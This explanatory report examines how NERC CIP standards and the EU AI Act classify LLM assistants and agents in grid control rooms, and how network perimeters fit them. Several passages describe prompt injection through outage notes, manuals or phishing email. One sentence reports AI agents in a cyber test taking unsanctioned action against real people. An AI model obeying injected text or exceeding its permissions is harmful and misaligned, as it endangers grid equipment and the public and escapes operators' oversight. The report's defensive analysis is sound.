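# Rules for general-purpose AI assistants in power grid and industrial control operations

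## How control rooms and plants are run, and where AI assistants enter

Electric utilities, water companies and factories run their physical equipment through computers. In the past few years, products built on large language models (LLMs) have begun to appear alongside those computers. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Grid operators now use or test such products to review maintenance requests, sort through alarms and find the right page of a procedure.

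Security rules for this work already exist. The most important in North America are the NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which utilities must follow or face fines. They were written on the assumptions that a utility can close off its networks, that users are people, that software changes only when someone changes it, and that an incident has an attacker. How far an AI assistant breaks those assumptions depends on what it reads, what it can change and where its model runs.

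### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, billing and personnel records. Much of the hardware is the same, but staff can catch up after a billing system goes down for an hour, while a malfunctioning controller can damage a transformer or put too much chlorine in drinking water. OT engineers therefore value continuous, safe operation above almost everything else. They keep equipment for decades and are slow to install any update that needs a restart.

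Engineers commonly use the Purdue model, which comes from factory automation, to group systems into levels from 0 to 5, running from equipment to office. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, used the model to classify uses of AI in a guide for owners of critical infrastructure. For each level, the table gives their account and an example from the grid.

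| Level | What sits there | Grid example | AI use, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | A circuit breaker on a transmission line | None directly; devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The remote terminal unit in a substation | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Local supervision | The system through which operators watch and switch substations | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
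| 3 | Site-wide or regional supervision | The historian, a database holding years of measurements | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 | Business systems | The application in which staff plan maintenance work | LLMs and agents for business processes; joint analysis of OT and IT data |
| 5 | Enterprise network | Corporate email and connections to cloud services | As level 4 (the guide treats the two together) |

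These levels fit the grid only loosely, since one control center may supervise hundreds of substations and its main software spans levels 2 and 3, but the broad pattern is still useful. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. Some tools now on trial take in live alarms, which puts them, or at least their data, below level 4.

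### From the operator's screen to the breaker

Grid operators work from two closely linked systems. The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects measurements and sends commands. The energy management system (EMS) uses those measurements to estimate the present state of the whole network (state estimation) and to test what would happen if a given line or generator failed (contingency analysis).

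Suppose an operator has to open a breaker in a distant substation so a crew can work on a line. The operator clicks the breaker's symbol on a simplified diagram of the substation and chooses "open". The software checks that this login has authority over the substation and that nobody has placed a safety hold on the breaker, then asks for confirmation. The command then goes to a front-end processor, a computer that handles traffic to and from the field, which puts it into a compact industrial protocol and sends it over the utility's communications network to the substation's remote terminal unit. Many utilities send two messages. The first selects the breaker, and the terminal unit echoes the selection back. The second tells the terminal unit to carry out the command. The terminal unit then closes an electrical contact, either directly or through a relay. Current flows through the breaker's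 trip coil, a latch releases and a spring drives the contacts apart. A small switch on the mechanism reports the new position back along the same route, and the symbol on the screen changes a few seconds after the operator began.

Nothing in the substation checks the reason for the command. The terminal unit carries out any properly formed command from the front-end processor unless an interlock or a local switch blocks it. A program that can put commands into this path therefore has the operator's power over the breaker, while one that only receives a copy of the measurements can affect the breaker only through a person who believes its output.

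Some switching is automatic. Protective relays trip breakers within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault, too fast for a person or an LLM to take part. The organizations that oversee whole regions mostly do not operate breakers themselves. For example, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, instructs transmission owners, whose operators do the switching. Power plants and waterworks follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale. An operator changes a target value on a screen, and a programmable controller moves the valve or pump.

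### NERC, FERC and the CIP standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes reliability standards for the bulk electric system (BES), the continent's high-voltage generation and transmission network. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. Compliance with NERC's standards was voluntary until Congress changed the law in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to some 50 million people. The Federal Power Act now authorizes FERC to establish mandatory reliability standards, as the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) notes in its account of its own legal position in *2026 Assembly Bill 825 Report to the Governor and Legislature* (Charles, Pham and colleagues, 2026).

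A NERC drafting team, made up largely of utility staff, writes each proposed standard and publishes it for comment. The industry votes on it, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC either approves it or sends it back. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a given subject, but it does not write standards itself. Utilities in the United States must comply with an approved standard from the dates set in its timetable. Regional bodies audit them, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. Canadian provinces make the standards binding through their own laws.

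The standards process is slow. In January 2023 FERC ordered a standard on monitoring traffic inside protected networks. It approved the standard in June 2025, and the first control centers have until 2028 to comply. LLM products typically go through several generations in that time.

The requirements under a CIP standard depend on the impact rating of the BES Cyber System, meaning one or more computers whose failure or misuse could harm the bulk electric system within 15 minutes. High-impact systems are those at the largest control centers, including the ones that coordinate reliability for whole regions. Medium-impact systems include, for example, those that control a power plant of 1,500 megawatts or more, or a substation operating at 500 kilovolts. The remaining systems on the bulk grid are low impact. Most of the detailed requirements apply to high- and medium-impact systems, while low-impact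 systems have far fewer. The rating depends on the electrical consequences of losing the equipment, not on how sophisticated the software is, and there is no separate category for AI.

Utilities are not required to follow the December 2025 guide, which CISA and ASD's ACSC issued with seven partners: the US National Security Agency's AI security center, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The same is true of a second guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued in May 2026. ASD's ACSC wrote it with CISA, the National Security Agency and the Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. Both guides contain only recommendations, including tight limits on what AI may decide or do. The first covers OT, while the second covers LLM-based agents in IT environments but is also meant for operators of critical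 infrastructure.

### Assistants, agents and the text they act on

An assistant answers questions or drafts work for a person, who decides what to do with the result. An agent can also act through software tools, with limited human intervention at each step. ASD's ACSC describes such an agent as an LLM connected to external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. Some agents can create other agents to handle part of a task. The same model can serve in either role, so a utility needs to look at the software around the model to tell which one it has bought.

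The most important part of that software is the set of tools, which lets an LLM do more than produce text. A developer gives the model a list of tools, with the name, description and required inputs of each. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, for instance to run a simulation on a particular case, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This exchange is a tool call. Some tools, such as a database search, only read data, and an agent limited to these cannot open a breaker, whatever errors its model makes. Other tools can write, which means they change a record, send an email or issue a command.

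Retrieval is a common use of reading tools. Before the model answers, a search program finds relevant passages, say in a utility's operating procedures, and adds them to the model's input. The model can then use current documents in its answer and cite them. This reduces invented answers, or hallucinations, but does not rule them out. Developers usually build some randomness into an LLM's output, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, so the same question can get different answers.

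The model receives the user's question, the retrieved passages and the results of tool calls as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the model will read, and the model treats it as an instruction. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email whose wording leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Web pages and tool outputs can also carry such text. The harm from an assistant is a misleading answer that a person may or may not catch, while an agent can take a harmful action under permissions the utility granted.

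### What is in use and what is on trial

Utilities' routine use of AI is mostly outside live grid operations. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, tasks for which older kinds of machine learning have long been used. PJM, the grid operator for a region from New Jersey to Illinois, uses a tool called HyperQ from Google's Tapestry project to review projects' applications to connect to its network. HyperQ checks, for example, the proof that a developer controls its site, and flags possible gaps to staff. Khan (2026), writing as PJM's chief strategy officer in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, ruled out any talk of autonomous grid operation.

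CAISO has taken AI further into operations with Genie, a tool from the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI) that helps staff review outage requests. These outages are usually planned. A company asks to take a line or generator out of service, and CAISO checks whether the grid can spare it. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, Genie reads the requests and their free-text notes, along with past outage records and operating procedures. In July 2025, staff were testing four agents one at a time, aiming to make the tool available in CAISO's outage software by December. At the end of that year, CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot (Mainzer, 2025, *ISO 2025 Year in Review*).

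*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 engineering conference panel, states that Genie had gone live in production by that summer. CAISO receives more than 700 new generation and transmission outage requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, Genie processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and has a report ready before reviewers start work. One agent answers questions about procedures, with citations. Another continuously monitors critical outages and raises alerts, which brings it closest to live grid operation.

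The only source for the claim of production use is the vendor, OATI, where Khuhro is a senior vice president, although a CAISO speaker presented the work at the panel. The eight minutes cover only machine time. Khuhro does not give an error rate or say how many hours reviewers now spend, which was the first measure CAISO had planned to track. Genie produces reports, answers, alerts and a map display, and reviewers make the final decision on every request. Neither Khuhro nor Latitude Media describes a connection to grid controls. The models run in OATI's own data centers, not on CAISO's premises or in a public cloud. The free-text notes come from outside companies, so they could be used for prompt injection.

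The other tools are at an earlier stage. EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, has built aLLarMa, an application that answers questions about alarms. A storm can set off many alarms in a short time, and an operator has to find the few that matter. In slides from March 2026, EPRI (2026) says the application reads live and stored alarms and network data, and answers plain-English questions with a table, a diagram and a written explanation. It can list all voltage alarms or find "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly. A recent addition suggests basic actions, but the slides show no function that sends a command. The model can run on a local server or a laptop with no internet connection, or in a private cloud with access to the leading commercial models. Anyone can try a demonstration version online, but EPRI does not report routine use in a control room.

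EPRI also states that the design keeps operational data apart from the LLM and eliminates hallucinations. The separation is plausible for the table, if ordinary software runs the search and the model only translates the question. It is less plausible for the written explanation, because the model presumably needs some of the data to explain the results. That explanation could also be wrong even when the table is correct.

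A second EPRI tool, Raphson, is an agent that drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, then sets up and runs batches of grid simulations and writes the report. Its tasks include checking and updating the settings of protective relays. It does this work away from the live network, but the settings eventually go into real relays, where an error may go unnoticed until the next fault.

The best-known research project is eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the model receives an operator's question along with live data from SCADA, state estimation and contingency analysis. The model proposes actions, and the system tests them in a digital twin, a physics-based simulation of the grid. The system filters out proposals that would cause serious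 disruption, and the operator chooses among the rest. eGridGPT could not carry out its own suggestions. It used only open models that run locally, to comply with the CIP standards.

The demonstration was much narrower than the design. A small open model took about a minute to match equipment names between the EMS and the separate models that planners use, a task that usually takes staff weeks. This is useful clerical work, but it is far from giving advice in an emergency. The report is now dated, although NLR's page *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, updated in October 2026, still refers readers to it. The agents that the page describes run planning studies, and human experts approve the decisions.

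The laboratory's newer control-room tool is SEA-IT, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool. Kroposki's December 2025 slide deck, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, shows it drawing on an alarm database and operating instructions and using tool calls to run other software. In his example, lines at many substations are down and no measurements are coming in. SEA-IT prompts the operator to answer yes or no to restarting a communications link, rerunning a power-flow calculation, and redispatching automatic generation control, the system that adjusts generators' output every few seconds. Rerunning the calculation is harmless, but redispatch changes what power plants do. Kroposki does not specify whether a "yes" sends the command or only prepares it, so it is unclear whether SEA-IT can write to the grid. According to Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026), the model runs on the premises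 with Department of Energy funding. SEA-IT is a research tool, and the hurdles to adoption that Choi lists include a lack of training data, which utilities keep under confidentiality agreements, and rare events that no model has seen in training.

Speakers disagree about whether the model can run in the cloud. Kroposki tells audiences that the CIP standards currently allow no cloud service. At the panel Khuhro describes, a speaker from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) pointed to demonstrated ways of building control-room applications in the cloud that comply with those standards.

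More tools are in development. Argonne National Laboratory presents its GridMind agent as a co-pilot for operators. In February, PNNL (2026) described a proposed national AI platform, led by NLR, that would support grid operators in real time. In July, PNNL (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to evaluate AI tools for emergencies and fast changes in supply and demand. Record-keeping may be a bigger obstacle to such plans than the models are. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

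## When an assistant counts as part of the control system

Whether the CIP standards apply to tools like Genie or aLLarMa depends on NERC's glossary definition of a BES Cyber Asset. A utility uses this definition to decide which of its machines belong to the control system, and nearly all the security duties follow from that decision. The definition gives a fairly clear answer for an office search tool and for an agent that can open breakers, but its wording supports either answer for an assistant whose advice operators almost always follow.

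### The definition, clause by clause

NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) shows the wording now in force alongside a revision that FERC has since approved. The table follows the order of the current wording.

| Wording | What it covers | Applied to an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "A Cyber Asset that" | A programmable electronic device, with its hardware, software and data | The server running the assistant; a model stored on it is part of that server |
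| "if rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused" | Loss, poor performance, or use for the wrong purpose | An outage, a wrong answer, or an attacker steering the model by prompt injection |
| "would, within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation" | The time from what the device did, or failed to do, to the harm | The clock starts when the assistant gives its output or fails to give it |
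| "adversely impact one or more Facilities, systems, or equipment" | Harm to some particular part of the grid | For example, a line that trips on overload |
| "which, if destroyed, degraded, or otherwise rendered unavailable when needed" | The loss of that part at the moment the grid needs it | A quiet night is no excuse if the same error would do damage on a hot afternoon |
| "would affect the reliable operation of the Bulk Electric System" | The part has to matter to the high-voltage network | An error on a neighborhood feeder usually falls outside |
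| "Redundancy of affected Facilities, systems, and equipment shall not be considered" | A utility may not argue that a second line would take over | The same |

Because the definition includes "misused" and "misoperation," a utility has to ask what the server could do while running, as well as what happens when it is off. For an agent, what it could do while running is the more important question. "Misoperation" has its ordinary meaning here (NERC's glossary has a separate, capitalized term for protective relays that fail to work as intended). Neither word requires an attacker, so a mistake by the model counts as much as an attacker hijacking it.

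In March 2026 FERC (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards and 22 new or revised definitions, mainly so that utilities can run grid software on virtual machines, several of which can share one physical computer. In the revised definition of BES Cyber Asset, the drafting team's final draft of April 2024 added "or Virtual Cyber Asset" after "Cyber Asset" and kept the 15-minute test and the words "misused" and "misoperation". The draft also treats application containers, which are commonly used to package AI software, as software belonging to the machine they run on. An assistant therefore still has no status of its own. Under FERC's timetable the new wording becomes mandatory in July 2028, though utilities could adopt it from late November 2026.

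The revision helps little with a model that runs in a vendor's data center, on devices the utility can't identify. Folkerth (2026), a member of the team drafting new standards for cloud services, writes in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that device-based standards cannot be applied to them. The team proposes to keep the 15-minute test but replace "Cyber Asset" with "cyber services or systems". In *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, Alrich approves of keeping the test but objects that the draft defines neither "service" nor "system", so an auditor might count every component of a product separately. That dispute could easily arise over an LLM product, since the model, the search index and each tool may come from different companies.

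Alrich, who sat in on many of the meetings that produced today's definitions, recalls the same trouble with "programmable", a word NERC never defined. Utilities and auditors came to a general understanding, but nobody wrote it down, and an auditor could change his mind. Alrich doubts that the new standards will be in use before 2030.

### From the definition to a rating

Under CIP-002, a utility groups its BES Cyber Assets into BES Cyber Systems according to the reliability tasks they perform, then assigns each system an impact rating by comparing the equipment it serves with a list of criteria. The utility reviews the results at least every 15 months, and a senior manager approves them. Since the rating depends on the equipment, identical copies of an assistant could be rated high impact in a regional control center and low impact at a small wind farm.

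FERC (2026) approved CIP-002-8 on the same day as the virtualization package. The standard changes how transmission companies rate their control centers. A center gets points for each line it monitors and controls, based on the line's voltage, and its systems are generally rated medium impact at 6,000 points. The standard excludes local networks that mainly serve their own customers.

The new version also changes the definition of a control center. A transmission owner has one if it has "the capability to control" equipment at two or more locations through SCADA. NERC wanted to end a confusion between control and authority. The change covers facilities, not software, but the reasoning also applies well to agents. An agent whose login lets it switch lines should be in scope even if a policy forbids it to switch them. The other half of the definition in NERC's *CIP-002-8*, which covers grid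 operators and power plant operators, still describes facilities "hosting operating personnel".

Almost the whole set of standards applies to a system with a medium or high rating. The utility must train and vet people with access, control network and physical access, install security patches, keep logs, prepare for incidents and recovery, record each software change, and check its suppliers. Some of these duties have an exception for equipment that can't perform a required action. The revised standards will let a utility use this exception, worded as "per system capability", without prior approval. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, and a utility could try to apply that description to a sealed AI product too. FERC was concerned about how loose the exception was and ordered NERC to write criteria, require an alternative safeguard and collect reports on each use.

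Low-impact systems have far fewer requirements, nearly all of them in CIP-003: security awareness, basic physical and electronic access controls, an incident plan, and precautions for portable devices and vendors' remote access. The owner doesn't have to keep an inventory of low-impact systems.

### Procedure search and alarm summaries

It is reasonable not to count a procedure-search assistant on the office network as part of the control system. If it fails, the operator can open the manual. If it returns the wrong passage, harm follows only if someone acts on it without noticing the error. The same is true of an out-of-date manual, which utilities don't treat as part of the control system. Excluding the assistant is less reasonable if control-room staff consult it in emergencies and have no other quick way to find a step.

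An alarm summarizer that reads a copy of live data, as aLLarMa can, comes closer to counting as part of the control system. If the summary becomes unavailable while operators still have the original alarm list on their screens, they lose some convenience. A bad summary is worse than none. Suppose a storm sets off 400 alarms in ten minutes and the summary leaves out a transformer's temperature alarm. The operator reads only the summary and doesn't reduce the load, and the transformer trips twelve minutes later. The assistant was degraded and failed to report an alarm it should have, and the grid lost equipment within 15 minutes.

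The utility could reply that the alarm was on the original list. It is hard to say whether the redundancy clause rules out that reply, because the clause covers "affected" facilities, systems and equipment, which might or might not include a second alarm display.

An assistant is often in scope simply because of where it is connected. NERC has a separate category, the Protected Cyber Asset, for other devices connected inside an Electronic Security Perimeter, the logical border around a BES Cyber System's network. These devices take the rating of the highest-rated system inside the same border, whatever they do. An alarm summarizer on a server inside a high-impact control center's perimeter is therefore rated high-impact even if it could never cause harm. If the summarizer instead works from a copy outside the border, it is in scope only if it meets the 15-minute test. The revised definition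 of a Protected Cyber Asset also includes virtual machines that share a processor or memory with the control system.

A laptop connected to the protected network for 30 consecutive days or less can fall into another category, Transient Cyber Asset, which carries lighter duties. An engineer who connects aLLarMa's laptop version for a week of storms would therefore follow different rules from one who leaves the same software connected all summer.

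### Drafted switching orders

A switching order lists the sequence of steps for taking equipment out of service or putting it back. Suppose an assistant drafts the order, and an operator reads it and carries it out in the energy management system.

There is a good argument that this assistant is not part of the control system. Its draft does not operate any equipment itself. A trained operator checks the draft against the diagram and can reject it, and the EMS has its own checks. If advice from a computer were enough, the definition would also cover weather forecasts and spreadsheets, and its limits would be hard to set. Alrich also reads the existing definition narrowly. He writes in a note that hosted software meets it only if the software has a real-time impact on the grid, which he thinks implies a direct connection to a sensor or actuator.

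The wording itself gives that side less support. It doesn't mention a direct connection, and it doesn't exempt harm that passes through a person. Utilities already treat EMS servers that only estimate the grid's state or display alarms as BES Cyber Assets, because an operator with a false picture of the grid makes bad decisions. Advice that people always follow also has the effect of control. If operators carry out 199 of every 200 drafts unchanged, the assistant is in practice choosing the switching, and the operator is only carrying it out. The one rejected draft is weak evidence that operators review the switching itself, since the operator may only have spotted a misspelled substation name.

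Timing is a better test of whether an assistant counts as part of the control system than whether a person is involved. For example, suppose two parallel lines supply a city and one is out for maintenance. The assistant's draft wrongly names a breaker on the other line. The operator opens it, and the power shifts to smaller lines, which overload and trip. The definition counts 15 minutes from the assistant's misoperation, which is when it produced the draft, not when the operator opened the breaker. The harm falls outside that window if the assistant produced the draft the previous afternoon, but inside it if the operator asked for the draft during an emergency and carried it out five minutes later.

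A utility that lets operators use the assistant's drafts in real time should treat the server as a BES Cyber Asset. A utility that limits the tool to next-day work, like Genie's nightly reports, has a sound argument for not classifying the server that way, provided that something stronger than habit enforces the limit. An auditor could still disagree, and the glossary doesn't settle the question.

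### An agent with its own EMS session

An agent that has its own EMS login with permission to operate equipment can open a breaker in seconds. The server it runs on is therefore a BES Cyber Asset under any reading of the definition, and the control center's rating applies to it. If the login allowed only viewing, the agent would be classified with the alarm summarizers, provided that the EMS enforced the limit and it didn't depend on an instruction in the agent's prompt.

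Deciding how far the system extends is harder. An agent's program may run on a server in the control center and call a model hosted elsewhere. The model's output determines the command, so the machines that run the model also meet the 15-minute test. If a utility classifies only the local server, its protections leave out the machines that generate the commands. The same problem arises without AI. Folkerth reports that some smaller companies already run power plant control centers in the cloud, and that these centers are growing past the 1,500-megawatt threshold for a medium rating.

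### How a product changes category

One product can pass through all four cases without a new purchase. For example, a utility buys a tool to search its procedures. Someone connects it to the alarm feed so that it can find the procedure that fits an alarm. Someone then adds a tool that fills in the switching-order form, and later gives that tool permission to submit the form. Each step may be a single setting in an administrator's menu. The national laboratory's SEA-IT could fall before or after the last step, depending on whether an operator's "yes" only prepares a command or sends it.

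The CIP standards are poorly suited to detecting such a change. The regular review under CIP-002 may be more than a year away. Change control under CIP-010 would cover a new tool, but only on systems already in scope at medium or high impact. An office assistant starts out of scope, so the change that brings it into scope goes through no CIP check. Utilities can fix this without waiting for NERC by repeating the 15-minute test whenever anyone adds a tool, a live data feed or a login.

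Operators can also come to rely more on an assistant without any technical change. If a control room gets used to the assistant's summary and stops assigning staff to read the raw alarm list, losing the summary becomes a serious event, and the earlier classification is wrong. A drill with the assistant switched off would reveal this reliance, which doesn't appear in any settings file.

### The European test

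The European Union's rule depends on a system's intended purpose and has no time limit. The EU AI Act (2024) treats AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other infrastructure. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.

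*Recital 55* of the EU AI Act explains that a safety component directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and safety, but the infrastructure can function without it. A water-pressure monitor is the standard example. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result a "narrow gateway". The European Commission's help page *Critical Infrastructure*, which refers readers to draft guidelines, lists uses that count as safety components and uses that don't. The table matches these examples to the four cases.

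| Case | Closest example from the European Commission | Its classification |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure search | AI for consulting a technical guide to network maintenance | Not high-risk |
| Alarm summary | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Alarm summary | Anomaly detection in grid data, for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
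| Drafted switching orders | Outage warnings on which a control center may act by switching loads | Not high-risk |
| Agent with its own session | Traffic monitoring that adjusts the traffic lights | High-risk |

The two examples for alarm summaries are hard to tell apart. In both, software finds something odd in grid data and a person decides what to do. A utility could describe the same product as either one.

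The European Commission's reasoning on outage warnings is also weaker than NERC's. The Commission correctly observes that a false warning creates no outage, but a missed warning can let one happen, and NERC's term "non-operation" covers that failure. The Commission also lists as exempt a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance at 15-minute intervals. It accepts that the system's errors can affect grid stability but exempts it on the grounds that it has no direct link to the harm.

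An agent that took over routine switching might become necessary for the grid to function. On a strict reading of the recital, it would then no longer be a safety component. The traffic-light example suggests that it still would be, and is the more sensible guide, since it would make little sense for the rules to stop applying as software gained more control. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on electricity supply, and a final version could still settle these points.

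The Act determines a product's "intended purpose" from the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents, which works badly for general-purpose products. A general-purpose assistant's documents describe answering questions and drafting text and are unlikely to mention breakers, so the product is not high-risk when the utility buys it. If the utility then sets it up as a safety component, Article 25 makes the utility the provider, with a provider's duties, including documenting the design and testing of a system whose model it didn't build and can't inspect. The vendor can protect itself by excluding grid control in its terms of use, but a control room could still try using the assistant that way, and NERC's test doesn't take the vendor's intentions into account.

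### What both tests leave out

Neither test covers harm that arrives slowly. An engineering assistant in the office may hold network models, relay settings and substation diagrams. Stealing these would not trip any equipment within 15 minutes, and the assistant does not protect any directly. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of whether the CIP standards keep up with the risks, includes a scenario in which an attacker steals such drawings from an engineer and, months later, gunmen attack the most important equipment. NERC's separate rules on BES Cyber System Information (BCSI) cover some of this data, including when it is held in hosted models, but they don't make the assistant part of the control system.

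The same gap applies to errors, such as a wrong relay setting from EPRI's Raphson that an engineer loads weeks later. Although the relay may well be a BES Cyber Asset, the tool that worked out the setting is not, and it probably isn't a safety component in Europe either.

Many small sites meet NERC's test but then face few duties. FERC has noted that most BES Cyber Systems are low impact. According to the Roadmap, most of the technology that runs generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside medium- and high-impact coverage, and that share is growing. Some of it belongs to smaller solar, wind and battery plants that have only recently had to register with NERC. The CIP standards set no enforceable minimum for large electricity users, companies that control many small generators together, or networks of car chargers. In Europe a small plant's size doesn't exempt it, but an agent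 at such a plant that only tunes output or forecasts demand would probably not be a safety component.

AI agents could make this worse by linking small sites. A maintenance contractor's agent might, for example, be able to log in to 40 solar plants of 50 megawatts each, all with different owners. Each owner would rate its own plant as low impact. Together the plants would produce 2,000 megawatts, more than the 1,500 at which a single power plant becomes medium impact. But a contractor that isn't registered with NERC doesn't have to rate anything. The Roadmap lists unregistered operators with remote access to power plants among its 22 main risks, but it doesn't discuss AI agents in that role.

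In March 2026 FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens protections for low-impact systems. NERC also wants to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for remote logins to these systems, and it plans to study whether basic measures such as inventories and patching should apply to them. CIP-003-11 doesn't require these measures, so the owner of a small plant could install an agent on its control network without recording it in any inventory.

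The Roadmap ranks "Targeting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools" 21st of its 22 risks, but this ranking is weak evidence that AI is a minor concern. The entry covers attackers who poison training data and leaves out accidental errors and agents with too much access. It has the same scores for impact and existing safeguards as insufficient low-impact security, which ranks 12th. The two differ only in likelihood, which NERC's staff judged partly by past incidents, and a new technology has few of those.

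## Air gaps and network perimeters

When a utility classifies a server as part of its control system, many of the resulting duties concern the network around it. The CIP standards depend on the utility being able to draw a border around its control network, list what may cross it and block everything else. An assistant makes that harder because it works best with live plant data, and the strongest models usually run on other companies' computers.

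### Four kinds of separation

People in the industry often say "air gap" when they mean a firewall with strict settings. The table uses the terms more narrowly.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it blocks | What still crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The control system has no network connection, wired or wireless, to any other network | All network traffic, in both directions | Whatever people carry in or out: USB drives, laptops, paper, text they retype |
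| One-way data transfer | A "data diode" sends data but has no physical means of receiving it, for example a light source facing a sensor | Anything coming in over that link, including commands and replies | A copy of the plant's data, going out |
| Demilitarized zone (DMZ) | A buffer network sits between the office and control networks, with a firewall on each side | Direct connections between office and plant | Traffic to and from the servers in the buffer |
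| Electronic Security Perimeter | A logical border surrounds the network of a BES Cyber System | Traffic that the utility has not listed as permitted | Permitted traffic, whatever it contains |

Unlike air gaps and data diodes, DMZs and Electronic Security Perimeters depend on software settings, because someone has to write their firewall rules correctly and keep them up to date. Utilities often combine these arrangements, for instance by sending measurements through a diode to a historian in the DMZ. The CIP standards don't require an air gap, and a large control center could not work behind one because it exchanges data with neighboring grid operators every few seconds.

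### Rules at the border and inside it

CIP-005 sets the rules for the network perimeter around high- and medium-impact systems. The utility must place every device in these systems that uses a routable protocol (in practice, internet-style networking) inside an Electronic Security Perimeter. Routable traffic across the perimeter must pass through an identified access point, usually a firewall. The utility must allow only the inbound and outbound traffic it needs through that point, record a reason for each permission and deny everything else by default. For all high-impact systems, and for medium-impact systems at control centers, it must also have a way to detect malicious communications at the perimeter. Further rules cover remote sessions and vendor connections.

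These rules work fairly well for an assistant on a server inside the perimeter. The server can't contact an outside model provider unless somebody adds a permission and records why. The limits on outbound traffic matter more than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations. A perimeter that checked only inbound traffic would not stop an agent like that.

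Firewall rules typically filter traffic by address and type, not by content. If the utility permits an encrypted connection to a model provider, both a harmless question and a full network diagram can leave through it. Some products also inspect content, but they look for known patterns, and a wrong switching step in the model's answer doesn't match any.

Border controls also miss traffic between machines inside the perimeter. CIP-015, the monitoring standard that FERC approved in 2025, requires utilities to collect data on this traffic, detect and evaluate anomalies, and keep the relevant records. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* lists the compliance dates. Control centers with high-impact systems, or with medium-impact systems that have outside connections, must comply from October 1, 2028. A second version, which FERC approved on August 10, 2026, extends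 monitoring to the systems that control electronic and physical access, starting at control centers in October 2029. Substations and other medium-impact sites follow in stages until October 2031.

Such monitoring could catch an assistant's server that suddenly starts contacting relays. It would probably not catch an agent that opens the wrong breaker through its normal session, because the command travels between the usual machines in the usual format. An agent's normal traffic also varies with what people ask it, so the utility may have to choose between frequent false alarms and a definition of "normal" so broad that it misses real problems.

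### Attacks need a path

The argument for isolation assumes that an attack needs a path to its target, that a utility can identify every path, and that a path stays closed once the utility closes it. If all three assumptions hold, it makes sense to spend money on securing the perimeter rather than every device behind it. This approach is attractive in OT, where many devices are decades old and hard to patch.

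The first premise, that causing harm requires a new path into the network, is true of intruders, but an assistant can cause harm without one. If the assistant leaves a transformer alarm out of its summary, the incomplete summary reaches the operator's screen through the connection the utility built for the assistant.

Prompt injection needs a path, but it can use one the utility has deliberately opened. For example, the firewall would let through an instruction injected into an outage note that CAISO's Genie reads, because the connection exists to carry those notes. The same could happen with a vendor's manual or a weather bulletin. An air gap doesn't help if staff load the document by hand.

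Isolation still limits the damage. An assistant with no outbound connection can't send stolen data to the attacker, and the attacker can't see whether the injected text worked or adjust it. The attacker has to write text that works the first time, perhaps weeks ahead, without ever having seen the system respond.

### Paths can be counted

A conventional control center can list the paths through its network perimeter because each one is a firewall permission with a recorded reason. That list is incomplete for an assistant, since one permission to read a document server may expose the model to thousands of files by hundreds of people, any of whom could change what the model does through what they write.

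A more useful inventory would list every source the model reads, who can write to each source, and what each tool can change. CIP-005 doesn't require such a list. Compiling one is manageable for an assistant with a fixed set of sources, but much harder for an agent that can add tools or start other agents while it works.

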